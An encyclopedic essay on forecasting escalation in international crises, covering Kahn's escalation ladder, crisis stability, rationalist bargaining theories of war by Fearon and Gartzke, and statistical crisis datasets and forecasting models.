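# Forecasting Escalation in International Crises and Its Effect on Crisis Stability

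## What escalation, red lines and crisis stability mean

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. In a crisis between armed states, escalation is dangerous, but governments also use it as a tool. They threaten, move troops and sometimes strike, hoping that the rival will give way before the fighting grows. Each government would like to know beforehand which of its moves the other will tolerate and which will lead to war. American strategists began to study this problem seriously in the 1950s, when nuclear weapons had made a wrong guess disastrous, and researchers now use statistics, wargames and computer models. They disagree about whether anyone can forecast a rival's reactions reliably, and about whether having such a forecast makes war more or less likely.

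Whether a move counts as escalation depends on how people perceive it. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, is built around this idea. A threshold is the point at which a state would actually respond with a sharply higher level of force, and according to the study, thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved. During NATO's bombing of the Bosnian Serb army in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the task. Serb leaders, who had not yet seen cruise missiles in that war, took them for a major escalation.

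A red line is a threshold that a state has declared or implied to its rival. It may differ from the state's actual threshold, since a government may bluff about a line it would not defend or keep quiet about one it would. The government may also not know its own threshold. RAND notes that American analysts cannot say with certainty how their own government would react if someone destroyed its satellites, and in many such cases the leaders themselves could not say until it happened. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a decision in a crisis depends on who is present, which studies the staff has finished and how forcefully particular advisers speak, so what a government will do is "not fully determinable in advance". A forecaster may therefore be looking for a threshold that does not exist yet.

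### Kahn's ladder

The best-known ranking of escalatory steps is the ladder that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, published in *On Escalation* in 1965. It has 44 rungs in seven groups separated by thresholds. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a hobbyists' page that appears to reproduce Kahn's wording, gives the full list.

| Kahn's group | Rungs | What changes on entering it |
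|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | The sides begin to play on the fear of escalation |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Someone "rocks the boat" |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Nuclear war stops seeming unreal |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | One side unmistakably chooses to use nuclear weapons |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attacks reach a superpower's homeland |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | All-out war begins, with limits on harm to civilians |
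| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Cities become targets |

On rung 1 of Kahn's ladder, the "ostensible crisis", governments use the language of crisis without quite meaning it. On rung 10, one of them breaks off diplomatic relations in a provocative way. Rung 21 is a small local use of nuclear weapons, which Kahn expected to serve more as a warning or bargaining move than as a way to destroy troops. The top rung is "spasm war", which a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) describes as a nation firing its total arsenal. Researchers have since had language models play simulated crises on a ladder adapted from Kahn's.

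Kahn called the escalation ladder a "methodological device", a convenient list of options, in passages collected by Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*. He added that no path from a low-level crisis to all-out war is inevitable, and wrote that nobody really knows the probability that things will go wrong. Kahn also devoted a chapter to the defects of the ladder metaphor. He thought a lift stopping at the floors of a department store, each with its own range of options, would serve equally well.

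His notes on individual rungs are more damaging, because they show that a move's position on the ladder does not settle how severe it will be in use. He wrote that the severity of a diplomatic break is hard to estimate in advance because it depends so much on the circumstances. A break with Moscow of the kind some right-wing Americans wanted might look frivolous. An exemplary attack on a population, his rung 29, would probably belong much higher in any crisis of the mid-1960s. A state can also reach a high overall level of escalation through acts that each sit low on the ladder, by retaliating in a second theatre while the first crisis is still hot.

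RAND adds two objections. The first is that a ladder has one dimension, but many pairs of moves have no agreed order. It is unclear, for example, whether the first conventional bombardment of a city is worse than the first gas attack on a military target. The second is that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort, but states can slide into a wider war without meaning to. Morgan, Mueller and colleagues prefer the image of someone crossing a steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. Kahn did allow for accidents (his rung 15 includes the accidental use of a nuclear weapon), but he gave them a fixed place in the sequence, and they can happen at any point.

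Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* reports that Kahn wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but that by 1965, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended safely, he thought leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least early on. One crisis that ended well is weak evidence for that view. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that all Cold War literature of this type relied on leaders choosing rationally, which they might rarely do once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

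### Directions and causes

Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict, through new weapons or new kinds of target. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict, traditionally into new territory. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, extends the idea to time and domains. The distinction is useful mainly as a reminder that a state with no good option for vertical escalation may have a horizontal one. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration suggested answering a Soviet attack in Europe by striking Soviet interests in Cuba or the Far East. The idea fell out of favour because Moscow might have thought victory over NATO worth the loss of those places. Many acts are both vertical and horizontal, such as bombing that moves gradually closer to an enemy capital.

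The causes of escalation matter more to forecasters than its directions. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British economy. It is inadvertent when the government intends the action but does not expect it to cross the rival's threshold. In 1950, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the Korean War if United Nations forces drove north, but China did enter. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the action. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

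Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies, which can work against each other. A state deters deliberate escalation with threats or rewards. Threats don't prevent inadvertent escalation, because the other side doesn't realize it is escalating and needs information instead. Preventing accidents requires safer machinery and clearer orders. RAND points out that measures to deter an enemy can make accidents more likely, and that gestures to prevent misunderstanding can suggest a reluctance to fight and so invite deliberate escalation. A forecast of the rival's thresholds would help most directly with inadvertent escalation. It would do little to prevent a navigation error, and it would help a government that wants to escalate as far as it safely can judge how far to go.

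### Crisis stability

Schelling opened his chapter on surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night, gun in hand, and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar expects this, and each suspicion is a reason to fire first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, had already asked whether such expectations could lead two rational players to fight even though neither gains from the fight itself.

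The predicament arises only when striking first brings an advantage and there is some doubt about the other side's restraint. Without the advantage, the doubt matters much less, because a state whose weapons would survive a surprise attack can afford to wait, and a rival who knows this has less reason to fear a hasty attack. Kahn made the same argument in 1960, in an extract that Wohlstetter reprints. Better warning is a less reliable solution. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and Schelling observed that, for the same spending, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack has good reason to accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which may then accept more false alarms too.

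Crisis stability in the narrow sense means that neither side gains by attacking first or fears that it must. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a comparison of national usages, takes as its baseline the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, a definition that others attribute to the American arms-control negotiator Edward Warner. According to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet experts of the Cold War also generally had "first strike stability" in mind.

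Other definitions are broader. Hermann, for example, defines crisis stability as mutual confidence that both sides will keep very strong disincentives to start a major attack, even under grave threat and provocation. Under such a definition, anything that pushes a crisis towards war reduces stability, such as a public commitment that a leader cannot abandon or routine military preparations that interfere with diplomacy.

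A gain in crisis stability in the narrow sense can be a loss in the broad sense. If both sides are sure that nuclear war would be unacceptably destructive, one of them may feel free to fight just below the nuclear threshold. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Forecasts can also affect the two kinds of stability differently. An estimate that the rival is about to attack directly affects the temptation to strike first. An estimate that the rival will tolerate one more raid doesn't change that temptation, but it makes the raid more likely. It is clearer to use "crisis stability" only for the narrow condition and "risk of war" for the rest.

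### Three tasks under one name

Forecasting escalation can mean ranking moves by severity, as Kahn did, estimating how often a certain class of crisis ends in war, or identifying a particular rival's threshold in a particular crisis. A head of government usually wants the last of these. Ranking moves contributes little to it, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose that two states, Arvia and Belmark, share a river border, and gunmen from Belmark kill a dozen Arvian soldiers. Arvia's general staff lists five replies from mildest to harshest: recall the ambassador, mass troops at the river, shell the outpost that sheltered the gunmen, destroy an air-defence radar inside Belmark, or seize a town on the far bank. Even if every officer in both armies agrees with this order, Belmark's threshold could lie below the first move, in any of the four gaps between moves, or above the last. The ranking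 fits all six positions equally well.

Statistics from past crises help narrow the question of whether a rival will fight, but they do not settle it. Suppose that in 100 comparable crises one side struck a military target on the other's soil, and that 30 of these crises led to war. Arvia should know this figure, but it would be the same whether each of the 100 rivals had been 30% likely to fight, or 30 had been certain to fight and 70 certain not to. Arvia therefore cannot tell from the figure alone whether its own rival is certain to fight, certain not to, or somewhere in between.

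Arvia's staff favours the radar because it stands far from any houses, but the radar also covers the approach to Belmark's missile base, and Belmark's generals would read its loss as the start of an attack meant to disarm them. The political scientist Barry Posen described a similar danger in the 1980s, when he argued that NATO strikes on Soviet air-defence radars in a conventional war could leave Moscow fearing a nuclear first strike. Belmark may therefore consider losing the radar worse than losing the town. If so, no cut-off point on Arvia's list describes Belmark's threshold, and the officers agreed only about moves in general. Arvia needs to know how a few people in Belmark's capital understand that radar, and they may never have discussed it.

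Pre-computing means storing an answer to one of these questions and consulting it when time is short. The answer may be an estimate ("a strike on their soil leads to war in about 30% of cases") or a rule ("if they mobilise, we mobilise"). An estimate leaves the decision open, while a rule settles much of it in advance. The German mobilisation plan of 1914 was a stored rule. It required troops to cross into Belgium and seize the rail centre of Liège, which gave Britain a treaty reason to enter the war. Keeping Britain out was a central aim of German diplomacy, but nobody outside the army could have explained this conflict to the chancellor.

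Stored answers about thresholds also go out of date. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused a sensation in the First World War, but by the Second hardly anyone expected submarines to fight any other way. Using nuclear weapons, by contrast, became a far more daunting step after 1945. Some thresholds appear only during a crisis, in response to events that nobody had considered, so a table drawn up beforehand cannot include them.

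### Calibration and base rates

A base rate is how often an event occurs in the relevant class of cases, before considering evidence about the case at hand. In Arvia, 30 of 100 crises led to war, so the base rate is 30%. Base rates matter because when an event is rare, most alarms from even a good warning system are false. If 50 of 1,000 crises lead to war, a system that flags 90% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950 raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A leader who hears an alarm should therefore put the chance of war at about one in three.

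A forecast depends heavily on which class of past crises it draws on. There are many border crises, but few resemble the crisis being forecast, and the closer matches, crises between nuclear-armed great powers, are very rare. According to OODA Loop, a trade publication, a later RAND report examined three such crises to see whether leaders had been able to identify their rivals' thresholds. RAND's researchers did not regard the three as a comprehensive sample, and there is no precedent for a major war between nuclear-armed states.

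A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell a dangerous crisis from a harmless one, since someone who answers every question with the base rate is perfectly calibrated over the whole class. Calibration also takes many cases to check. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten separate crises a 70% chance of war, there is still about a 15% chance that five or fewer will end in war.

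Calibration cannot be tested on a single crisis. Suppose Arvia's analysts estimate a 70% chance that Belmark will fight if Arvia destroys the radar. If Arvia destroys it, Belmark will either fight or not, and both outcomes are compatible with the estimate. If Arvia heeds the warning and spares the radar, its analysts never learn whether Belmark would have fought.

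## Bargaining theory: why a rival's threshold is hard to know

If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome at once and avoid the losses of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated this as the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting always causes losses, so a settlement that both sides prefer to war should almost always exist. Many common explanations for war show why fighting might look attractive, but they don't explain why the two sides failed to reach a settlement they both preferred.

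In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 by agreement. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off. More generally, let p be A's probability of winning a war, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B, measured as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. The upper limit is B's threshold, because B does better by fighting if A takes more. A may estimate p by counting B's tanks, but b also depends on how much B cares about the prize, which is much harder to observe.

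This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, look indivisible, but Fearon considers this a weak explanation for war because governments can add money or trade one issue against another. The United States, for example, paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. Fearon also sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses. For rational governments, two main obstacles to a deal remain. One is private information about strength or resolve, combined with reasons to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, where a state may have no way to bind itself to a bargain it will later want to break.

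### A gamble on the rival's resolve

An example with invented numbers shows how private information can lead to war. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. A's losses from fighting would be 10. B's would be 10 if B is tough and 30 if B is soft, and only B knows which it is. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

A tough B expects 40 from war (half of 100, less 10), so it accepts a demand of 60, which leaves it 40. A soft B expects only 20 from war, so it accepts a demand of 80. A's two sensible choices are to demand 60, which either type would accept, or 80, which only a soft B would accept.

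| A's demand | If B is tough | If B is soft | A's average if B is tough with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | B accepts; A gets 60 | B accepts; A gets 60 | 60 |
| 80 | B fights; A expects 40 | B accepts; A gets 80 | 64 |

By demanding 80 instead of 60, A gains 20 if B is soft and loses 20 if B is tough. A therefore does better on average by demanding 80 whenever it thinks the probability that B is tough is below 0.5. If that probability is 0.4, A demands 80 and the chance of war is 40%.

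A has made no mistake here. Its estimate of 40% may be exactly right, and it may know what each type of B would do. The two sides also agree about who would win. Fearon's model shows that war can begin without a disagreement about relative strength, although the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with one. War is still wasteful, because when A meets a tough B, each side expects 40 from fighting but would have received 50 from an equal split.

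Fearon proves a similar result for a rival whose costs could lie anywhere in a range. If H(c) is the probability that B's cost is below c, and h(c) is the corresponding density, then A's best demand x normally satisfies 1 − H(x − p) = h(x − p) × (x − p + a). The left side is the chance that B accepts, which equals A's expected gain per unit of extra demand. The right side is the added risk of war per unit, multiplied by what A loses if war comes. If A's own costs are low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

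### Why B cannot simply tell A

A cannot find out whether B is tough by asking. A soft B would also claim to be tough, since A would reduce its demand from 80 to 60 if it believed the claim. A knows this and ignores the answer. In Fearon's model, when announcements don't directly affect either side's payoffs and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. A declared red line may be accurate, but it has the same weakness, because a bluffing government would have declared it too.

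A signal is informative when it requires a sacrifice that a less resolved state would not make. Governments can signal by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that their citizens will punish them for breaking. In the example, a soft B would give up as much as 20 to pass for tough, so a signal that required less would not show that B was tough. A tough B would gain nothing from proving itself, because A would then demand 60 and leave B with what it expected from war. A resolved state has a reason to signal when it can hope for better terms, but convincing signals tend to be dangerous. Fearon points out that a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it would fight.

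His main historical example is July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany supported Austria, since open support would have made Germany look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking the British directly what they would do. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

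States can also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the quality of its own largely untested army. Sharing this knowledge might have persuaded the Russians to compromise. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

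### War in the error term

Fearon conceded that private information and incentives to misrepresent it are always present in international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, went much further, arguing that the cause of any particular war usually lies in the error term, the part of an outcome that the measured variables in a statistical model do not explain.

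His argument begins with the factors that both sides can see. Suppose that A in the example becomes stronger and everyone knows that its chance of winning has risen from 50% to 70%. B now expects 20 from war if it is tough and nothing if it is soft, so A chooses between demanding 80 and demanding 100. Demanding 100 is still better for A whenever the probability that B is tough is below 0.5, and if that probability is 0.4, the chance of war is still 40%. The change in the military balance gives A a larger share but leaves the chance of war the same, because governments adjust their demands to factors they know about.

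A government cannot base its demands on factors it does not know about. Whether a crisis ends in war or peace must then depend on something particular to the case that the government making the demand could not see. Gartzke compares this to poker, where nobody would have a reason to bet if every player always held the same known hand, and to financial markets, where prices already reflect what investors know and only surprises move them. He writes that researchers may learn to identify crises, but that their ability to say which ones will become wars will probably be "little better than the naive predictions of random chance".

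Gartzke supported this claim with a proof based on Fearon's $100. A's cost of war is 20, and B's cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to an upper limit C, which is at most 50. In the proof, A demands 50 + C/2, the most that a B with average costs would accept. Half of all possible Bs have below-average costs and fight, so the chance of war is 50% whatever the value of C. Gartzke therefore expected crises with all the conditions for war to include a "shadow sample" of peaceful outcomes as large as the sample of wars.

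Gartzke himself helped correct a mistake in the proof. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) explained in *Testing War in the Error Term* that it had left out A's own cost of war. Because a higher demand risks a war that would also hurt A, A asks for less. A's best demand is 40 + C/2, and the probability of war is 1/2 − 10/C. If C is 50, for example, A should demand 65 instead of 75, and the chance of war is 30%. The lower demand gives A an average of 54.5, compared with 52.5 for the higher one. If C is only 20, A demands 50 and there is no risk of war.

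As in the original argument, whether B fights depends on a cost that A cannot see, so an observer who knows only what A knows cannot tell which way a particular crisis will go. But the odds are no longer even. With C at 50, someone who predicted peace every time would be right in 70% of cases. The odds also depend on things that an observer might know. Suppose that in the tough-or-soft example war costs A 30 instead of 10, and everyone knows it. If the probability that B is tough is 0.4, demanding 80 now yields only 56 on average, so A demands 60 and the chance of war falls from 40% to zero. Gartzke was right that known factors affect the terms of a settlement, but some of them also affect the risk of war.

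Coletta and Gartzke were less optimistic about what researchers could do with this. The rate of war in the model depends on A's costs and on the whole distribution of B's possible costs, and researchers will struggle to measure either. Democracies might find war more costly than other states do, for example, but they would not necessarily fight less often if their rivals also differ. Gartzke had argued that large samples could test such theories and single case studies could not. Large samples lose much of that advantage when researchers do not know what rate of war to look for.

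### Single cases and rates

The argument limits what anyone can predict about a single crisis, but it still allows for an accurate base rate. An analyst could be right that 40% of crises like A's end in war and still not know which rivals will fight. Gartzke also accepted that theory can identify many pairs of states that lack a quarrel or the means to pursue one, and so will not fight. A model may therefore score well across all pairs of states largely by predicting peace, yet be of little help to a government already in a crisis.

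A forecaster can do better with information that A lacks. For example, a spy in B's cabinet might report that B is soft. Gartzke agreed that access to private information could make war predictable. The forecaster needs good intelligence for this, because the public data A already uses will not reveal B's type. If the report reaches A, A will change its demand, so the forecast may alter the crisis it was meant to predict.

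Gartzke's conclusion also depends on leaders being right on average. If they consistently underestimate certain rivals, an outsider who notices the pattern can predict wars that the leaders do not expect. Fearon gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. A rational leader who meets unexpected firmness should consider whether the rival is stronger than it seemed, and lower his estimate of his own chance of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in an international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's resolve. He suggested that limits on leaders' reasoning might explain more disagreements about relative power than military secrets do. Real governments may therefore be somewhat more predictable than ideally rational ones.

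### When both sides know everything

Gartzke's main argument leaves out commitment problems, which can cause war even when neither side has private information. Suppose a disputed province yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year would keep both years' yield. A's chance of winning is 30% this year but will be 80% next year, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. B expects 130 from fighting now (70% of 200, less 10). If B waits, A can offer it at most 100 this year, and next year A will be strong enough to leave B with only 10 (20% of 100, less 10). B would get at most 110 by waiting, so it attacks.

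Both states would do better than in a war if B received 140 over the two years and A received 60, since A expects only 50 from war. But A would have to promise to take only 60 next year, when it could take 90, and nobody could make it keep that promise. B therefore goes to war to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it is sure that A would never attack. Fearon sees a similar fear in Finland in 1939, which refused to give up some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad because it did not trust him to stop there.

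A first-strike advantage creates a different commitment problem, which bears directly on crisis stability. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, that war costs each side 10, and that whichever side attacks first has a 61% chance of winning. Each then expects 51 from a surprise attack. No division of 100 can give both sides that much, so any agreement leaves at least one of them better off attacking. Fearon doubted that this extreme case occurs often, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. A smaller advantage reduces the number of settlements that would hold, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous. Fearon also notes that the political scientist Robert Powell had disputed whether rational adversaries could fall into the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

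Forecasters can observe some causes of commitment problems, such as economic growth, new army divisions and which side of a border has the high ground, but they cannot directly observe resolve. Powell (2006) argued that commitment problems may help overcome the limitations of explanations based on information. He also concluded that disputes over supposedly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. It seems reasonable to infer that wars caused by commitment problems are easier to predict, but this is a conjecture drawn from the models, and no measured success rate supports it.

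Gartzke doubted that commitment problems explain many wars. He argued that if a state fights because its rival cannot credibly promise restraint, the war must continue until one side can no longer carry on, unless the fighting itself makes that promise believable. He therefore expected such wars to be long and very costly, and also rare, because governments should go to great lengths to avoid them. In the example above, though, victory settles the matter because the winner keeps the province. His objection is strongest where both sides survive the war and their relative power can shift again.

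Even a visible commitment problem is little help in predicting when a war will start. Before 1914, German leaders saw Russia's military power growing and feared how Russia would use it. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's action against Serbia, but it made them more willing to risk war. A forecaster who understood this could have identified the rivalry and the period as dangerous, but would still have had to guess whether Russia would fight over Serbia.

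### When risk is the instrument

In all these models, B decides whether to fight. Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly outside anyone's control. A government with nuclear weapons cannot easily convince a rival that it would start an all-out war over a minor dispute, since doing so would be suicidal. But it can raise the risk of an all-out war that neither side wants, for example by putting forces on alert or fighting a limited war in which errors and misunderstandings could spread.

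He compared it to a driver who speeds up until an armed hitchhiker throws his gun out of the window. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would gain nothing by accelerating, because the hitchhiker would know the driver would never reach sixty. The threat works because each increase in speed adds some danger, but the driver is also exposed to that danger before the hitchhiker has had time to comply.

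Schelling also worked out how large such a risk must be. If a rival gains 1 by defying a threat and would lose X in the disaster, the threat deters it when the probability of disaster is above 1/(1 + X). The risk must pass 10% to deter a rival that would lose 9, but only 1% to deter one that would lose 99. The threatening state wants the lowest risk that works, in case it has misjudged the rival. To find that risk, the state needs to know X, but a rival's fear of war is as hidden as its resolve is in Fearon's model.

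American troops in Cold War Europe were commonly seen as a trip wire, meaning that a Soviet attack on them would put the United States at war. Schelling instead described "a graduated series of trip wires", each with its own chance of setting off general war. He thought that people who ask only whether a trip wire will work are "mistaking two simple extremes for a more complicated range of probabilities". A forecaster may therefore find no particular move that brings war and no safe region below it. If each of ten successive steps carries a 5% risk, the chance that at least one of them leads to war is about 40%, although no single step looks especially dangerous. Getting through the first few steps without war is also little evidence that such steps are safe.

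Later theorists built formal models of brinkmanship, the deliberate use of shared risk to make a rival give way. Powell (1988) modeled a nuclear crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve. Most such accounts gave conventional military strength almost no role. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) added a trade-off between power and risk. He found that the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. The size of an attack therefore depends partly on the attacker's guess about its rival, and a small attack may mean that the attacker is being cautious because it does not know the rival's threshold.

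A larger attack is not always riskier than a smaller one. In Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the risk of accidental nuclear war grows the longer the fighting lasts. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for a false alarm or a misread map to start a nuclear war. In his model, the chance that a conflict ends in a nuclear exchange is n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))), where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n measures how quickly nuclear accidents arise, and α measures how quickly conventional fighting ends the conflict. If n and α are equal, the chance is 20% when the sides are evenly matched and about 8% when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

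A state might therefore use overwhelming force to reduce the nuclear risk. Schram suggests that this helps explain the Soviet Union's rapid suppression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956, which he thinks Powell's model cannot account for. Powell's model does fit the restraint that India and Pakistan showed in the Kargil War of 1999. Schram's explanation of Hungary is plausible, but his model assumes that time is the main source of danger. He acknowledges that a large first strike or rushed decisions might themselves raise the risk, and he leaves those cases to future research.

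States may also be able to judge thresholds well enough to act on them. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that limited conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if, among other conditions, the challenger has a military option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. A government that relies on such an option must believe it knows roughly where its rival's threshold lies, and that belief could be wrong for the reasons Fearon gives.

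The idea that leaders lose control of events is also open to question. Jacques Hymans, introducing H-Diplo|RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), recalls an article in which the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that there was very little evidence that this happened in 1914. If Trachtenberg is right, the best-known example of a war that escaped everyone's control resulted from leaders' decisions. But Schelling's mechanism needs only a small probability of accidental war, and the historical record is too short to rule that out. If each of ten crises carried a 2% chance of accidental war, there would still be an 82% chance that none of them led to one.

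## The statistical record of forecasting war and escalation

Researchers may be able to say how often a certain kind of crisis ends in war, even if nobody can tell which rival will fight. To do this, they need a list of crises that includes the ones that ended peacefully. The standard list, the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project's *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. Political scientists founded the project in 1975.

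Under ICB's rules, a crisis begins when the leaders of at least one state perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of military hostilities. Researchers then code what triggered it, which states took part and how violent it became, with full-scale war as the top category. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) used an earlier edition of the dataset, in which 98 of 470 crises (21%) became full-scale wars.

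That rate depends heavily on what counts as escalation. *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), uses a broader measure that includes both serious clashes and full-scale war. By that measure, about 69% of crises escalated when leaders saw the threat as existential, and about 37% did when the stakes were lower. A leader told that "crises like this one escalate 40% of the time" needs to ask whether that means a border clash or a war.

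Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state explicitly threatened, displayed or used force short of war against another. It covers states' actions but not their leaders' perceptions. Palmer, McManus and colleagues (2022), in *The MID5 Dataset, 2011–2014*, call it the most widely used dataset on conflicts between states. The dataset contains many errors. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, a corrected version, proposes removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, because they do not meet the dataset's own rules. For 19 of them, no available source could confirm the original coding. It makes major corrections to another 34% of the data.

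The two versions also treat wars differently, according to *The Data*, an online guide. In the original, coders record that a dispute became a war but leave out everything that happened afterwards. The corrected version includes those later events. Anyone studying escalation therefore has to check which version a model used.

ICB Events, or ICBe, breaks each crisis into separate moves. For *What is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024), human experts and a language model went through ICB's written accounts of 475 crises sentence by sentence, recording who did what to whom. The researchers kept only details on which two experts, or one expert and the model, agreed. Adding the model's coding raised the number of observations from 9,358 to 15,487. *ICBeLLM* (2024) presented a proof of concept for doing this coding with openly available models on consumer hardware, which would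 make it much cheaper to cover new crises.

### How researchers fit and score a model

A forecasting model is a formula that turns features of a crisis into a probability of war. Researchers choose the formula's weights so that its probabilities fit the outcomes of past crises as closely as possible. A good fit is weak evidence that the model can forecast other crises, because a flexible enough formula can also fit coincidences. The proper test is out of sample, which means that researchers hold back some crises, fit the model to the rest, and compare its probabilities with the outcomes of the crises they held back.

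The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where war is 1 and peace is 0. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of war scores 0.09 if war occurs and 0.49 if it does not. Giving every ICB crisis a 21% chance of war would score about 0.17, and a model must score lower than that to improve on the base rate.

Iakhnis and James fitted a simple model of this kind. It adds up a score s from six features of a crisis and converts s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The table starts with a crisis outside the Middle East that involves one or two states, far apart but otherwise similar, with no long-running conflict and no violence at the outset. Each later row adds one feature, using the published weights.

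| Features of the crisis | Score s | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| Plus a long-running conflict that has included long wars | −1.9 | 13% |
| Plus a violent trigger | −1.0 | 27% |
| Plus more than six states involved | 1.1 | 75% |

The probabilities, which range from 1.6% to 75%, are fitted, and Iakhnis and James describe their results as illustrative. The jump in the last row is the least useful to a forecaster. A crisis that is turning into a war tends to draw in other states, so the number involved may be partly a result of the escalation that the model is supposed to predict. On the first day, a government might know everything in the third row but not how many states will become involved.

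Out-of-sample tests on conflict between states are much rarer than fitted models. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) found only a handful and suggested that the structure of conflict data makes prediction hard with existing methods. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) cites an earlier finding that no statistical model could predict an international conflict with a probability above 0.5. A user who treated only probabilities above 0.5 as warnings would never have received one from such a model. The models may still have been well calibrated, because if the facts that decide a crisis are hidden, as bargaining theory suggests, a well-calibrated model will seldom give a very high probability for a single case.

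*Triangulating War* (2018) describes a stricter test. The researchers fitted a model to the years 1816–1990 and used it to predict which states would have deadly disputes in 1991–2001. A model with measures of the wider network of relations among states did much better than a baseline without them. One measure of the improvement was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen case of conflict a higher probability than a randomly chosen case of peace. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

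The measure can overstate a model's skill because the model gets credit for every pair of states, such as Bolivia and Nepal, that was never likely to fight. *Triangulating War* therefore also used precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted conflicts that occurred, and recall is the share of actual conflicts that the model predicted. The threshold for a fatal dispute is also much lower than for a war, so success on this test would not show that a model can predict which crises will become wars.

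Douglass and colleagues tested their model by estimating, as each crisis unfolded, how many steps remained before it ended. A step is a sentence of the crisis narrative that reports at least one event. They divided the 475 crises into ten groups and made the estimates for each group with a model fitted to crises from the others. The model used the number of steps since each of 140 behaviours and details last occurred. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, the estimate was 10 steps. It fell as signs of a settlement appeared, rose when a U-2 spy plane was lost, and dropped to 4 after an agreement, a withdrawal and an explicit end to the crisis.

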